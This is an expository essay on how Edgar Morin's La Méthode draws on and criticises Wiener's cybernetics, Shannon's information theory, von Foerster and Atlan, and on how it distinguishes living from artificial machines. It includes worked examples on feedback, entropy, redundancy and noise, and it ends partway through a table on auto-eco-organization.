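# Edgar Morin on cybernetics, information and the difference between living and artificial machines in La Méthode

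## The book, its author and the ideas he borrowed

The French sociologist and philosopher Edgar Morin considers a living being a machine, by which he means a physical being whose organized activity transforms and produces things. He sees artificial machines, from the mill to the computer, as an inferior kind and not the model for all machines, because people have to design, build and repair them, while a living being keeps making itself.

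Morin developed these ideas in the first two volumes of *La Méthode* (1977 and 1980). Much of his vocabulary comes from cybernetics and information theory. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, in 1948. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, put forward his theory of information the same year. J. L. Roland Belanger translated Morin's first volume into English as *Method* (1992) and wrote a long introduction to it.

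### How a sociologist came to cybernetics

Morin, born Edgar Nahoum in Paris on 8 July 1921, took the name Morin in the wartime Resistance and kept it. He died on 29 May 2026, aged 104, according to The Star's *Edgar Morin* (2026). He had degrees in history, geography and law, worked as a journalist, and in 1950 joined the CNRS, the French national research centre. He was best known abroad for *Chronicle of a Summer*, the 1961 documentary he made with Jean Rouch, according to Duchêne's *Edgar Morin, France's 'intellectual grandfather', dies aged 104* (2026). Neither the film nor his writing on death, cinema and fifty years in the life of a Breton village required thermodynamics or the theory of automata.

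The change began in 1969, when the Salk Institute for Biological Studies in California invited him for a stay. According to Schurmans and Luengo Gonzales in *Biography Edgar Morin*, he met the biologist Jacques Monod there and took up information theory, cybernetics and systems theory, the general study of wholes made of interacting parts. Morin traces the first outline of *La Méthode* to the Salk Institute and the first draft to New York in September 1973.

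In the same year, 1969, a circle of scientists, thinkers and politicians began to meet in France as the Groupe des Dix, the "group of ten". Dicks (2019), in *Physics, philosophy and poetics at the end of the Groupe des Dix*, describes it as a French answer to the Macy Conferences. At those American meetings, held from 1946 to 1953, Wiener, Shannon and the mathematician John von Neumann discussed the new sciences of control and communication. Morin's companions included the biophysicist Henri Atlan, the philosopher Michel Serres and the biologist Henri Laborit. The politicians Michel Rocard and Jacques Delors also took part, since the group first hoped to apply these sciences directly to politics. That hope had partly faded by the time the group dissolved in 1976. Dicks argues that Morin and Serres had by then also given up the analogy between living beings and regulated devices on which cybernetics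 was founded.

It is hard to say how much Morin owed to California and how much to Paris, because the two influences began at the same time and involved the same ideas. In his acknowledgements, Morin puts Atlan ahead of any institution, writing that Atlan "woke me from my empirical sleep" with the idea that disorder can create. Atlan also introduced Morin to Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster then led him to the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who were working on how living systems produce themselves.

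Morin was meanwhile trying to bring biologists and social scientists together. In September 1972, with Monod's backing, he and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini held a colloquium at the Royaumont centre, where 36 scholars from around the world discussed what a science of man might be. The two organizers edited the papers into three volumes.

A year later Morin published *Le Paradigme perdu: la nature humaine* ("The Lost Paradigm: Human Nature"), which had taken him four years to write. In it he argued that a human being is at once an individual, a member of a society and a member of a species, and that none of these can be reduced to another. He thought that research since 1960 on ape behaviour and human prehistory had connected the animal and the human, which anthropologists kept apart. He already started from the theories of Wiener and Shannon, because he thought they applied to devices, organisms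 and societies alike.

Morin later called that book a "premature branch" of *La Méthode*, because it rested on the idea of self-organization before he had explained what the "self" meant or what organization was. He came to think that organization is physical before it is biological or social, so his project about human beings opens with stars, eddies and heat.

### The six volumes and the five sources

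Morin published *La Méthode* in six volumes, about 2,500 pages in all, between 1977 and 2004. His argument about living and artificial machines is in the first two. Volume 1, *La Nature de la nature* ("The Nature of Nature"), has three parts. The first is about order, disorder and organization in the physical world, the second is about cybernetics and what Morin calls machine-beings, and the third is about information. This volume discusses life only as a development of physical organization. Volume 2, *La Vie de la vie* ("The Life of Life"), is about living organization itself: the organism, its genes, and the environment on which its independence depends. The last four volumes cover knowledge, ideas, human identity and ethics.

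Morin had expected to treat organization within systems theory and cybernetics as he found them. As he wrote, the two theories became starting points and finally scaffolding, which he had to take down once it had raised him high enough. In notes for the second edition of volume 1, dated September 1980, he added that he would now shift the emphasis from information to computation, as he had done in volume 2. This change affects the whole thesis, because volume 2 describes every living cell as a being that computes.

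He borrowed chiefly from five people:

- Wiener supplied feedback, and the proposal to study control and communication in animals and machines as one subject.
- Shannon supplied a measure of information, along with the notions of redundancy and noise.
- Von Neumann supplied a comparison between natural and artificial automata, in which the living kind can go on working amid disorder.
- Von Foerster supplied the principle of "order from noise" (1960) and the idea of recursion, a process whose products are needed to produce the process itself.
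- Atlan supplied, in papers of the early 1970s, a way of fitting that principle into Shannon's theory, so that chance disturbance could add to an organization as well as damage it.

In his introduction to Morin, Belanger says the originality lies in how these ideas fit together, not in any one of them. Belanger was a friend and admirer of Morin, but his judgement is measured, and Morin's own list of influences supports it. Readers therefore need to know the borrowed concepts in their original form to see how Morin changed them.

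### Feedback

Feedback, which Morin calls *rétroaction*, is the return of an effect upon its cause. His example is central heating. Without a thermostat, the boiler burns fuel and heats a room, but somebody has to notice when the room is cold and act. A thermostat measures the room's temperature against a fixed norm. Whenever the temperature falls below that norm, the thermostat's signal starts or increases combustion until the room is warm again. The room's temperature, which was only the last effect in the chain, now acts on its own cause, the burning of the fuel.

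In negative feedback, the response counteracts the deviation. If a room is 4 degrees too cold and its thermostat-controlled heating closes half of the remaining gap every ten minutes, the gap shrinks to 2 degrees, then 1, then 0.5. If the thermostat is wired in reverse, so that the boiler fires when the room is too warm and stays off when it is too cold, the feedback becomes positive. If each interval now adds half of the current deviation, a room 4 degrees too warm will be 6 degrees too warm, then 9, then 13.5. Nothing inside the loop will stop the rise, which continues until the fuel runs out or the boiler breaks. "Positive" here means that the effect reinforces its cause, whether or not anyone wants the result.

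Wiener thought the same principle applied to living things. Dicks notes that, on Wiener's account, a predator chasing its prey corrects its course much as an anti-aircraft weapon does. Morin's interest in the thermostat was slightly different. Before it was introduced, the fuel supply, boiler and room were three separate things in a row, and people made the adjustments between them. The thermostat makes them depend on one another automatically, as parts of a new whole that can maintain an otherwise improbable state. Without regulation, the boiler will burn too hard in the short run, and the house will eventually reach the same temperature as the street.

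### Entropy

That long-run levelling is an everyday example of rising entropy. When an engine uses energy, some of it becomes useless for further work, though none of it vanishes. A heat engine needs a temperature difference to run, and running reduces that difference. The German physicist Rudolf Clausius named the measure of this loss of usable energy entropy. In a closed system, by which Morin means one that receives no energy from outside, entropy never falls on its own. Such a system usually ends at a uniform temperature, at which no more work is possible.

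In 1877 the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann explained the drift by counting arrangements. Four molecules can split between the two halves of a box in 16 ways. Only one of the 16 puts all four on the left, while six put two on each side. With a hundred molecules, the odds against finding all of them on the left are about 10³⁰ to one. The molecules spread out because there are far more ways of being spread out than of being gathered together, not because a force pushes them. In this account, entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit the state that an observer sees, and a system left to itself moves towards the states that the most arrangements fit.

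Boltzmann's account made order, rather than disorder, the thing to explain, because orderly states are improbable. Morin builds the opening of volume 1 on this reversal. A flame, a heated house and an animal can all keep their own entropy from rising for as long as energy flows through them, but they raise the entropy of their surroundings. None of them breaks the second law of thermodynamics, which forbids entropy to fall in a closed system.

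In the main text of volume 1, Morin moves rather freely from loss of energy to loss of order and then to loss of organization. These are different quantities, and only the first two have a standard place in physics. His 1980 notes are more careful. There he does not reduce disorder to entropy, and he takes from thermodynamics a general tendency towards dispersion, which means that organized things tend to disintegrate.

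### Information and redundancy

Shannon was working on a practical problem for Bell Labs, which wanted to send messages cheaply and without mistakes. In his scheme, a transmitter sends signals through a channel to a receiver that shares its code. Along the way, the signals are subject to noise, which is any random disturbance, such as stray movements of electrons in a telephone wire. To work out how much a channel can carry, Shannon needed a way to measure information, and he based it on surprise. A signal carries no information if the receiver could have predicted it with certainty, and one bit if it settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities.

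For a source that emits symbols with probabilities p, the average information per symbol is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the symbols. Take four symbols. If they are equally likely, each has probability 1/4, and H comes to 2 bits: two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any of them. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the sum changes.

| Symbol | Probability p | Bits if it occurs (−log₂ p) | Share of the average | A code that fits |
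|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 | 111 |

The shares add up to 1.75 bits. The source is a little more predictable than it could be, and so each symbol says a little less on average. Redundancy expresses this shortfall as a fraction of the maximum:

R = 1 − H/Hmax

Here Hmax is 2, the value for equally likely symbols, and R is 1 − 1.75/2, or 12.5%. The last column of the table illustrates this figure. A plain code with two binary digits per symbol needs 2,000 digits for a thousand symbols, while the code in the table needs about 1,750 because it gives the most common symbol the shortest sign.

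Morin gives only the formula H = K ln P, where P is the number of equally probable states and K is a constant. Shannon's general formula reduces to this when every symbol is equally probable.

Redundancy protects a message from noise, though it looks like waste and people who pay by the word cut it out. Morin's example is the classified advertisement, with its missing articles and clipped words. In the short code above, A followed by B is sent as 0 and then 10. If noise turns the first digit into a 1, the receiver gets 110 and reads a single C, so one wrong digit destroys two symbols. In the plain code, the same error would spoil only one. People on a bad telephone line add redundancy by saying a number twice. The best amount of redundancy therefore depends on how noisy the channel is.

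Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory of information. An engineer has to build a line that can carry any message, and what it takes to carry a message does not depend on its meaning. Morin illustrates this with the legend of Tristan and Isolde. Isolde watches for a ship whose sail will be white if her lover is coming back and black if he is dead. If she thinks the two equally likely, either sail gives her exactly one bit of information. Morin thought leaving out meaning did little harm in telephone engineering, where the people at either end of the line supply it themselves. He worried more about biologists applying the same notion of information to genes, where there is no speaker or listener to supply the meaning.

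## From Wiener's feedback to a general idea of the machine

Morin leaves the question of how genes can carry meaning until the third part of volume 1. In the second part, he tries to show that some things, such as an eddy in a river, organize and regulate themselves without information, and that organisms and devices are later variations on the same pattern. He begins with Wiener, whom he credits more than his attacks on cybernetics might suggest.

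### What Morin took from Wiener

Before cybernetics, people saw a machine either as an instrument made by a society or as a mechanism for engineers to study. Wiener set aside the question of who had made it and treated it as, in Morin's words, "a physical being which organizes". In such a description of a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun, how detection, calculation and movement depend on one another matters much more than the list of metal parts.

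For this, Morin calls cybernetics the first general science of organization. It was general because Wiener's concepts applied to both guns and animals. Earlier physiologists such as Claude Bernard had studied only how living bodies keep their internal conditions steady.

In the same step, Wiener treated the machine as an independent thing, although it depends entirely on the society that builds it. Morin also complains that Wiener was too focused on machines under command to produce a theory of machines in general.

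Morin tries to supply a general idea of the machine. For him, a machine's products and performances must result from its own organization. Two rocks that collide in a landslide may make gravel, but they meet by chance, and neither is a machine. He uses "production" in the old sense of bringing something into existence, which includes more than stamping out identical parts in a factory. In this wider sense, a machine may produce itself among other things.

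### From feedback to the recursive loop

Feedback, as Wiener's engineers used it, corrects how a thing works. A thermostat also joins fuel, boiler and room into a new whole, but its loop creates only their joint behaviour. The boiler exists whether or not the heating is on.

An eddy behind a rock, by contrast, forms when the rock deflects the current and streams of water running against each other curl round. Once the water is turning, the rotation draws more of the current into the spiral, carries it round, faster near the centre than at the edge, and then expels it. While it is inside, this water keeps up the rotation that draws in the next water to arrive. The eddy therefore keeps its shape even though its molecules are constantly replaced. If the river dries up, the eddy ceases to exist and cannot be restarted.

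The eddy is recursive because its own products keep producing it. Morin credits von Foerster with putting recursion at the centre of living self-organization, and claims as his own its extension to nonliving things. Feedback then becomes a special case of recursion. Morin compares Wiener's idea to a planet that had been taken for a sun until von Foerster's light showed what it was. He calls what the eddy does "production-of-self" rather than "self-production" because he reserves the prefix "auto" ("self") for life.

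Morin insists that the loop must be both open and closed. It must be open to receive energy, without which it would run down, and closed to have a shape of its own, because a current that never turned back on itself would just pass by.

One can still object that the rock and the river, more than the eddy itself, produce the eddy. Morin quotes the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who compared eddies to organisms and the stones that shape them to genes, but added that the comparison would need something like a stone that could duplicate itself. Morin replies that current, stone and swirl produce the eddy together. That seems right as physics, but it makes the "self" in production-of-self a matter of degree, and for an eddy the degree is small. He more or less accepts this when he writes that an eddy has only a fragile self.

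Dicks points out that Wiener used this image too, describing human beings in 1954 as "whirlpools in a river of ever-flowing water", patterns that last while their material changes. Wiener did not build his theory on that remark, but it makes his view look closer to Morin's than Morin suggests.

### Regulation without signals

Stars provide Morin's best evidence that the loop came before information. A cloud of gas contracts under its own gravity, which pulls more strongly as the cloud becomes denser. The core heats up until nuclear fusion begins and pushes outward. Gravity and fusion then counteract each other. If the star contracts further, its core gets hotter, fusion speeds up and the star expands again; if it expands too far, it cools and fusion slows. These two opposed processes regulate the star without a separate device to measure its temperature and compare it with a norm.

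According to Morin, regulation by signals first appears in living beings and then again in cybernetic devices. He thinks engineers were misled about the order because they first noticed the loop in equipment where it worked by signals.

Morin's claim depends on the meaning of information. In Shannon's statistical sense, any two quantities that vary together carry information about each other, and the temperature of a star's core and its rate of fusion certainly vary together. Morin is right only if information means signals that something reads and acts upon. He generally uses the word this way, but someone who strictly follows Shannon need not accept that definition.

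The contracting cloud is also a case of positive feedback. Morin says cyberneticians had condemned positive feedback because it amplifies deviations, but here it creates a star. He credits Magoroh Maruyama with rehabilitating the idea in 1963, in what Maruyama called a "second cybernetics". Morin then applies it to life. Each organism regulates itself, but organisms also multiply, and nothing in reproduction sets a limit. Predators, competitors and food shortages slow the growth from outside, so a population's numbers tend to follow an S-shaped curve. Morin argues that negative feedback alone would produce organization without evolution, while everything would drift apart if there were only positive feedback.

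Maruyama's paper came fourteen years before *La Méthode*, which weakens the charge against cybernetics as a whole. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had written on self-organization as early as 1947, and he later described "ultra-stability", a system's ability to remain stable under stress that would normally destabilize it. Morin finds the idea useful but insufficient, because he wants a word for stability that is maintained by instability. *The Emergence of Edgar Morin's Complex Thinking* suggests that he was perhaps too strict, because no theory starts out complete, and Maruyama and von Foerster were developing cybernetics when they added what he found missing.

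Morin partly agrees. He praises a "rich" cybernetics that includes Wiener and Ashby, and says that von Foerster had already gone beyond it. He is therefore criticizing the simplified version that spread through biology and management, though he traces its faults back to Wiener's own starting point.

He also says that cybernetics had no place for disorder. But according to *Feedback, Cybernetics and Sociology*, Wiener himself traced the birth of cybernetics to the discovery that chance is a fundamental element of the universe. The two disagree about the role of chance, which Wiener saw mainly as something organization had to resist, while Morin thought organization could also use it.

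### The family of machines

With the loop in place, Morin can apply the word "machine" to five kinds of thing.

| Kind of machine-being | What it runs on | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Star | Gravity and nuclear fusion, with the fuel already inside it | Light, heat, heavier atoms and its own continued existence |
| Eddy, whirlwind or flame (a "wild motor") | A flow of water, air or fuel from outside | Movement or heat, and its own form |
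| Living being | Food and energy from its surroundings | Its own components, its behaviour and its offspring |
| Human society | The interactions of its members, through language and work | Culture, institutions, tools and public works |
| Artificial machine | Energy, materials and instructions that people supply | Goods, movement or calculations, but not itself |

Cyberneticians started at the bottom of this table, taking the device as their model and applying it to the organism and then to society. Morin starts at the top and reaches the device last. He compares this change to the Copernican revolution. Ptolemy could say a good deal about the planets even though he put the Earth where the sun should be. Cyberneticians could likewise learn something about organisms even though they put the device, which Morin sees as a satellite, at the centre.

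In this scheme, life is a machine that makes machines, because the reproductive cycle produces individual organisms, and they keep the cycle going. Morin's account of society borrows from the American historian Lewis Mumford, who saw the ancient kingdoms as "megamachines" made of people. Mumford estimated their labour force at 25,000 to 100,000 men and their power at about 2,500 horsepower. Mills and engines appeared much later, in societies that already worked this way, and Morin thinks of these devices as artificial limbs of the megamachine.

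Morin excludes some things from his general idea of the machine, such as the water cycle. Water goes from sea to cloud to rain to river and back, carving valleys on the way, but the cycle has no existence apart from the processes that compose it, so he calls it a mechanical process rather than a machine-being. He is undecided about the atom, because its constant activity maintains it, yet it seems to need no energy from its surroundings.

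The genealogy is partly a claim about dependence, which is hard to dispute, since devices depend on societies, people on plants and animals, and these on sunlight. It is also a claim about descent, and here some of Morin's astronomy is wrong. He says our Sun forged the hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen in our bodies and ejected the Earth. Hydrogen dates from the Big Bang, earlier stars made the other three, and the Earth formed from the disc of gas and dust around the young Sun. Replacing "the Sun" with "stars" would fix most of this. Even then, descent would not establish likeness, because the same stars supplied the atoms in a pebble, which is not a machine even by Morin's broad standard. Any case for grouping suns with organisms therefore has to rest on the recursive loop.

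### One concept for suns and cells

Morin's concept of the machine may be too broad to explain much. He says near the start that every active organization is a machine, so a star is one almost by definition. He saw this risk, and wrote that he wanted no confusion between the sun, an automatic punching machine and a living organism.

Morin answers with a concept that has several centres. If biologists take the artificial machine as their model, they will look for specialized parts, a program, a strict purpose and accurate copying, and they will tend to treat disorder as a fault. If they take the star, they will notice enormous waste, regulation that arises from conflict, and new things that form without a plan. Organisms have features of both, since they copy their genes and also produce novelty. Morin thinks neither model can settle what life is, though each helps explain it.

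In a similar reading on the French research site Rhuthmos, the contrast that matters to Morin is between creative and repetitive processes, not between natural and human machines. His treatment of language supports this reading, since he counts language as a machine of human origin that repeats the same words yet produces an almost unlimited number of new statements.

Morin adds that the description depends on where the observer draws the boundary. The observer can treat a candle flame as an open system with the wax as its store of fuel, or treat the flame and candle together as a small light-producing device belonging to a society that makes candles.

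Morin's general idea of the machine is good advice about method, because it guards against the common mistake of arguing from "organisms are machines" to "organisms are like the machines we build". An astronomer would learn nothing new about stars from it. The idea of the recursive loop is more informative, because one can check whether stopping a process only stops the thing from working, as with a boiler, or destroys it, as with an eddy or a flame.

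### Who commands the command?

Morin thinks Wiener made a great discovery when he joined communication to control. Signals use very little energy, and a weak one can start a powerful engine or coordinate distant parts. But Morin objects to ranking command above communication. In the devices Wiener studied, information turns into instructions, so communication becomes a means of command. Morin reports that Wiener later wondered why he had put the two together, but showed no surprise that command ranked above communication.

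Part of this charge depends on the word "control". Wiener used it, and for an engineer it can mean no more than keeping a quantity near a target. *O Método*, the Portuguese translation of volume 1, has *comando*, which sounds much more like giving orders. But even in the engineer's sense, somebody has to choose the target. According to Dicks, Morin's point is that self-regulation makes no sense without a goal, and cybernetics does not explain where goals come from. A power behind the computer that directs a machine "programs the program, commands the command", as Morin writes, and a theory that begins with the finished device will leave that power out.

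Morin introduces the apparatus (*appareil*), the part of an organization that processes information and turns it into orders for the rest. Computers, brains and states are all examples. The French word for computer, *ordinateur*, suits him because it suggests both putting things in order and giving orders. An apparatus can assess a situation and choose a response, which frees the whole organization from some outside pressures. It also makes the other parts carry out its choices.

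English readers can easily miss the concept of apparatus, because the translation often has "machine" where Morin means "apparatus". The state is "the Machine of machines" in English but *o aparelho dos aparelhos*, the apparatus of apparatuses, in the Portuguese *O Método*. The Portuguese also has *aparelho* where the English calls the machine a master concept whose absence leaves biology and politics blind. This changes the argument. A sun is a machine but has no apparatus, so a general theory of machines would not fill the gap Morin complains about.

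A second difficulty concerns *asservissement*, which means servo-control in French engineering and enslavement in ordinary French. Morin intends both meanings. He quotes the French writer on cybernetics Albert Ducrocq, for whom controlling a system means "commanding it without suffering its reaction". Morin explains that the controller receives the reaction and uses it to correct the action, but the reaction can never change the command. The English translation uses "control", "harnessing" and "enslavement" at different points. The Portuguese mostly keeps to *subjugação*, which makes it easier to see that Morin is applying one idea to servomechanisms, farming and slavery.

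Morin concedes that the word seems to have only a technical meaning in an isolated device, and a rudder has no interests for a servomechanism to violate. But the same structure can occur in a society. The temperature of a room changes how hard the boiler works but never changes the setting on the thermostat. Similarly, when a government consults its subjects only to enforce its policy more efficiently, their answers can change how it enforces the policy but not the policy itself. Unlike the rudder, the subjects have interests. Whether real societies work like this is a historical question, which Morin treats in very general terms. He also qualifies the picture by saying that even the strictest despotism depends on spontaneous dealings among its subjects that nobody commands.

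He finds no such one-way command in living things. The nucleus of a cell seems to issue instructions, but the genes need the rest of the cell to exist. The brain directs the body but depends on it for nourishment. Plants coordinate themselves without a brain, and sea urchins and starfish do so with a network of nerves that has no centre.

The political risk comes from applying to society a model that does not even fit organisms. An engineer who does this sees society as a vast device that needs to run smoothly, free of disorder and directed towards industrial output. The model serves whoever already controls the apparatus, because it leaves out the question of who sets the goals. Morin accepts that automation spares workers heavy and tedious labour, but he expects tighter control through information in exchange. In a sentence kept in *O Método* but missing from the English version, he writes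 that the subjugation of cybernetic devices may be the prelude to a new, informational subjugation of people by people. Rhuthmos' *Edgar Morin and the Rhythms of Information* presents the apparatus as Morin's answer to this ethical and political bias.

Morin is less than fair to Wiener here. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, Wiener replied to the French theologian Dubarle, who had imagined machines that govern, that the nearer danger was some people using such machines to control the rest. *The Emergence of Edgar Morin’s Complex Thinking* also notes that Wiener shared Morin's concern about reducing living beings to artificial machines. Morin knew Wiener's book, since he quotes it on how organisms resist decay, but his chapter on command does not mention these warnings. He can still reply that Wiener's warnings concern the use of the theory, whereas he wants the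 theory itself to include the people who give the orders.

Morin's alternative is "sy-cybernetics", the art or science of piloting together. The term adds a prefix meaning "together" to cybernetics, which takes its name from the Greek for steering. In Morin's sketches, command and communication act on each other. In one version, those who receive orders can send back responses that change those orders. In another, a cooperative or community communicates first, and command arises out of that. He thinks organisms already work by this kind of mutual influence. He asks whether the idea is wise or delirious for human societies, and he warns that any hope for it is naive if it ignores the apparatuses behind social communication. He does not explain how a large society would settle a disagreement, or act quickly in an emergency, without some apparatus to decide for it.

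## Information, noise and self-organization

By the 1970s biologists commonly described genes as a coded programme, using terms from Shannon and computing. In the third part of volume 1, Morin asks what these terms can mean inside a cell.

### What Morin kept of Shannon and what he found missing

Morin keeps Shannon's idea that information is a relation and not a thing, since the sail gives Isolde information only because she was waiting for it and did not know its colour. He also keeps the link to physics that Léon Brillouin drew in the 1950s from the puzzle of Maxwell's demon. This imaginary creature guards a small door between two boxes of gas, letting only fast molecules through in one direction and only slow ones in the other. One box heats up while the other cools, apparently without any energy being used. Brillouin replied that the demon must see the molecules, that seeing them takes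 energy, and that this raises entropy at least as much as the sorting lowers it. Morin concludes that all information requires some expenditure of energy. Later physicists, including Rolf Landauer and Charles Bennett, traced the unavoidable increase in entropy to erasing the demon's memory, not to seeing the molecules as Brillouin had thought.

Morin's most familiar complaint is that the bit ignores meaning. He says a poem by Rimbaud would contain the same quantity of information if somebody shuffled its letters. This is true only if one counts each letter separately. In French, as in English, some letters rarely follow others, and Shannon's measure can take this into account. In 1948 Shannon put the redundancy of ordinary English at roughly half. A source of shuffled letters therefore has a higher entropy than a source of French. This strengthens Morin's point, because gibberish then contains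 more information than poetry by Shannon's measure.

Shannon left meaning out of his theory on purpose. *The Emergence of Edgar Morin's Complex Thinking* also quotes him doubting that any single concept of information would serve every application. The complaint that his theory ignores meaning is therefore a weak criticism of him.

Morin's criticism of the bit as a measure of information works better against people who applied it outside its original field. He points out that the human genome contains fewer bits than that of wheat, so bits cannot rank organisms by complexity. He also imagines two loyal members of rival parties watching their leaders debate on television. Each hears his own leader confirm what he already knew and the other leader talk rubbish. One could count the bits broadcast, but hardly any information has reached either man. What counts as information, redundancy or noise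 depends on the receiver's convictions as well as on a shared language.

### Where information comes from

Morin's more serious complaint is that Shannon's scheme doesn't explain how information originates. The message enters the channel complete, "like Athena armed from head to toe", and can only deteriorate on the way. But there was a time before genes or books existed, so information must have arisen and grown.

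If genes contain a programme, nobody wrote it, and it cannot run or copy itself without the proteins whose production it directs. *Biology and complexity* (2019) describes the view Morin opposed, in which information passes from DNA to protein and never back, and random mutation is the only source of novelty. When Monod and his colleague François Jacob met the Groupe des Dix in the early 1970s, Morin surprised the others by calling this account too linear and predicting that the genome would prove much more complex.

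In Morin's scenario for the origin of life, organization comes first and information last. Chemical reactions in a warm soup form loops that sustain themselves, as an eddy does. Some loops come to combine molecules that duplicate themselves, molecules that speed up reactions, and molecules that react and need rebuilding. Most of these loops break up, but the duplicating molecules are stable enough to survive and join new loops. Gradually one molecule's presence comes to act as a signal for another, and much later a code appears. Morin presents the story half in fun and admits that the last step happened "in an unimaginable way", so the scenario gives a plausible order of events but doesn't explain how the code arose.

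In Morin's view, information exists only where something can use it. Egyptian hieroglyphs were marks on stone until Champollion deciphered them, and DNA outside a cell directs nothing. Rhuthmos compares this with Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that language is an activity and that grammars and dictionaries preserve only its dead remains.

Morin still has to explain how information can grow. A mutation is an error in copying DNA, so in Shannon's terms it is noise, which should damage the message. It usually does, but occasionally a mutation leads to a more complex organism. Morin calls this a gaping problem, and he turned to von Foerster and Atlan for help.

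### Von Foerster's magnetic cubes

Von Foerster proposed "order from noise" in a 1959 talk, published the following year as "On Self-Organizing Systems and Their Environments" and included in his collected essays (von Foerster 2003). He began by arguing that self-organizing systems do not exist. If such a system and everything it interacts with are enclosed within a boundary, the total entropy inside must rise, so the whole becomes less organized. The term "self-organizing" makes sense only for a system in constant contact with surroundings that supply it with energy and order.

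To measure order he used Shannon's redundancy, R = 1 − H/Hmax, which is 0 in complete disorder and 1 when the position of one element fixes all the others. A system organizes itself if R increases with time, which can happen because H falls or because Hmax rises. For example, with invented figures, if a growing system goes from H = 1.0 and Hmax = 2 to H = 1.2 and Hmax = 3, its actual disorder, H, increases, but R rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Pouring sand into a bucket does not raise R, because the grains land at random and H rises along with Hmax.

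The cubes illustrate the first way. Von Foerster imagined small, light cubes with a magnetized square glued to each face, so that either a north or a south pole points outwards. The poles can be arranged in ten different ways. He imagined putting the cubes in a box with tiny glass pebbles, which let them slide about, and shaking the box.

- If every face of every cube has its north pole outwards, the cubes repel one another and no order appears.
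- If half the cubes are of that kind and the other half have a single face of opposite polarity, nearly all of them join up in pairs.
- If each cube has three north faces meeting at one corner and three south faces meeting at the opposite corner, the cubes build an elaborate connected structure.

For the pairs, he calculated that order (R) rises from zero to 1/log₂(en), where e is about 2.718 and n is the average number of cubes in each region of the box. R reaches about 0.21 with ten cubes per region and about 0.12 with a hundred. He admitted that this result was unimpressive.

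The shaking supplies what von Foerster called "cheap undirected energy", and the magnets stick together when chance brings them into a suitable position. Principia Cybernetica's *Order from noise* gives a more general version, in which random disturbance helps a system reach more stable states. A ball rolling across a dented tray will stop in the first hollow it meets, even if there is a deeper one nearby, and a little shaking may free it. Von Foerster likewise said that a system with no noise could freeze into a state that was "altogether wrong".

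### Atlan's arithmetic

Atlan's 1972 paper "Du bruit comme principe d'auto-organisation" ("Noise as a Principle of Self-Organization") brought the idea into Shannon's theory, and changed it considerably in doing so. Suppose that x and y are two parts of a system and that y is supposed to copy x. The ambiguity, H(y|x), is the uncertainty about y that remains for somebody who already knows x. Noise increases it. The information that passes from x to y is

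T = H(y) − H(y|x)

whereas the variety of the two parts taken together is

H(x,y) = H(x) + H(y|x)

Ambiguity is subtracted in the first formula and added in the second. For an engineer at the receiving end it is pure loss. An observer of the whole system, however, can see it as a degree of independence between the parts. In an invented case where x is 0 or 1 equally often, the figures in bits are these:

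| How y copies x | Ambiguity H(y\|x) | Passes from x to y | Variety of the pair H(x,y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| With an error 11% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Not at all: y is random | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Both formulas are standard identities of information theory, but it is less clear what they show about organization. Variety is greatest in the last row, where x and y are independent, yet two independent coins do not form an organized system.

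Atlan therefore needs redundancy as well. Rearranging the formula for R gives

H = Hmax(1 − R)

Noise may lower Hmax, by damaging parts or limiting what they can do. It may also lower R, by loosening the constraints that make the parts repeat one another, and this raises H. The outcome depends on which effect is larger. Here is another set of invented figures:

| Stage | Hmax | R | H |
|---|---|---|---|
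| Before the disturbance | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| After some noise | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.33 |
| After much more noise | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.26 |

At first the system loses redundancy it can spare and becomes more varied. Later, little redundancy is left to turn into variety, but the damage continues. Once R reaches zero, H equals Hmax, and any further damage lowers both. A system that started without redundancy could not have gained anything from noise.

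Gene duplication is a real case of this kind. An ancestor of the Old World monkeys and apes had one gene for a pigment sensitive to longer wavelengths of light, and a copying error produced a second. One copy kept doing the original job, so the other was redundant and free to change. Mutation made it different, and Old World monkeys and apes now have separate pigments for red and green.

Atlan and von Foerster thus use the same formula, but von Foerster's cubes become more ordered as R rises, while Atlan's system becomes richer as R falls. The title of Atlan's 1979 book, *Entre le cristal et la fumée* ("Between Crystal and Smoke"), helps to reconcile them. A crystal repeats itself throughout, and smoke has hardly any lasting pattern. Living things need something of both, so whether an organism benefits from more or less redundancy depends on how much it already has.

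Morin adopted Atlan's conclusion that noise can turn redundancy into variety, but made little use of the mathematics. Dacunha-Castelle (2011), in *Les intuitions logiques d’Edgar Morin*, observes that probability theory has only a small place in *La Méthode*, and that Morin does not present noise as a probabilistic idea. Morin uses the word for stray electrons, mutations, crossed telephone lines, the scattering of seeds and fruitful misunderstandings between scientists. This meaning is so broad that the claim that organization needs noise is very hard to test.

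Biologists now pay much more attention to random variation inside cells, and many have seen this as belated recognition of Atlan. *Henri Atlan's early writings* is more reserved, crediting him with an early criticism of the genetic programme but finding his point of view at odds with molecular biology.

### Auto-eco-organization

At the end of his discussion of noise in Volume 1, Morin promises to show that living organization works "despite, against and thanks to noise". In Volume 2, he develops this into a theory of how an organism stays independent in surroundings it does not control. He had called for such a theory in 1974. According to Pena-Vega (2011), in *L’émergence d’un nouveau mode de pensée*, Morin thought that a living being draws energy from its environment and, like all animals, also draws organized complexity from it, because that environment is itself alive.

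The theory's full name is auto-(geno-pheno-ego)-eco-re-organization. *The Emergence of Edgar Morin's Complex Thinking* explains each part, and a barn swallow can illustrate them.

| Term | Meaning | In the swallow |
|---|---|---|
| Auto | The being carries out its own organization | It keeps itself warm, finds food and repairs its tissues |
| Geno | What it inherits | Its wing shape and its tendency to migrate |
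| Pheno | The actual individual, formed by inheritance and circumstances together | This bird, with its own strength, scars and knowledge of a nesting place |
| Ego | It acts with itself at the centre | It sorts what it meets into food, danger, mate or rival |
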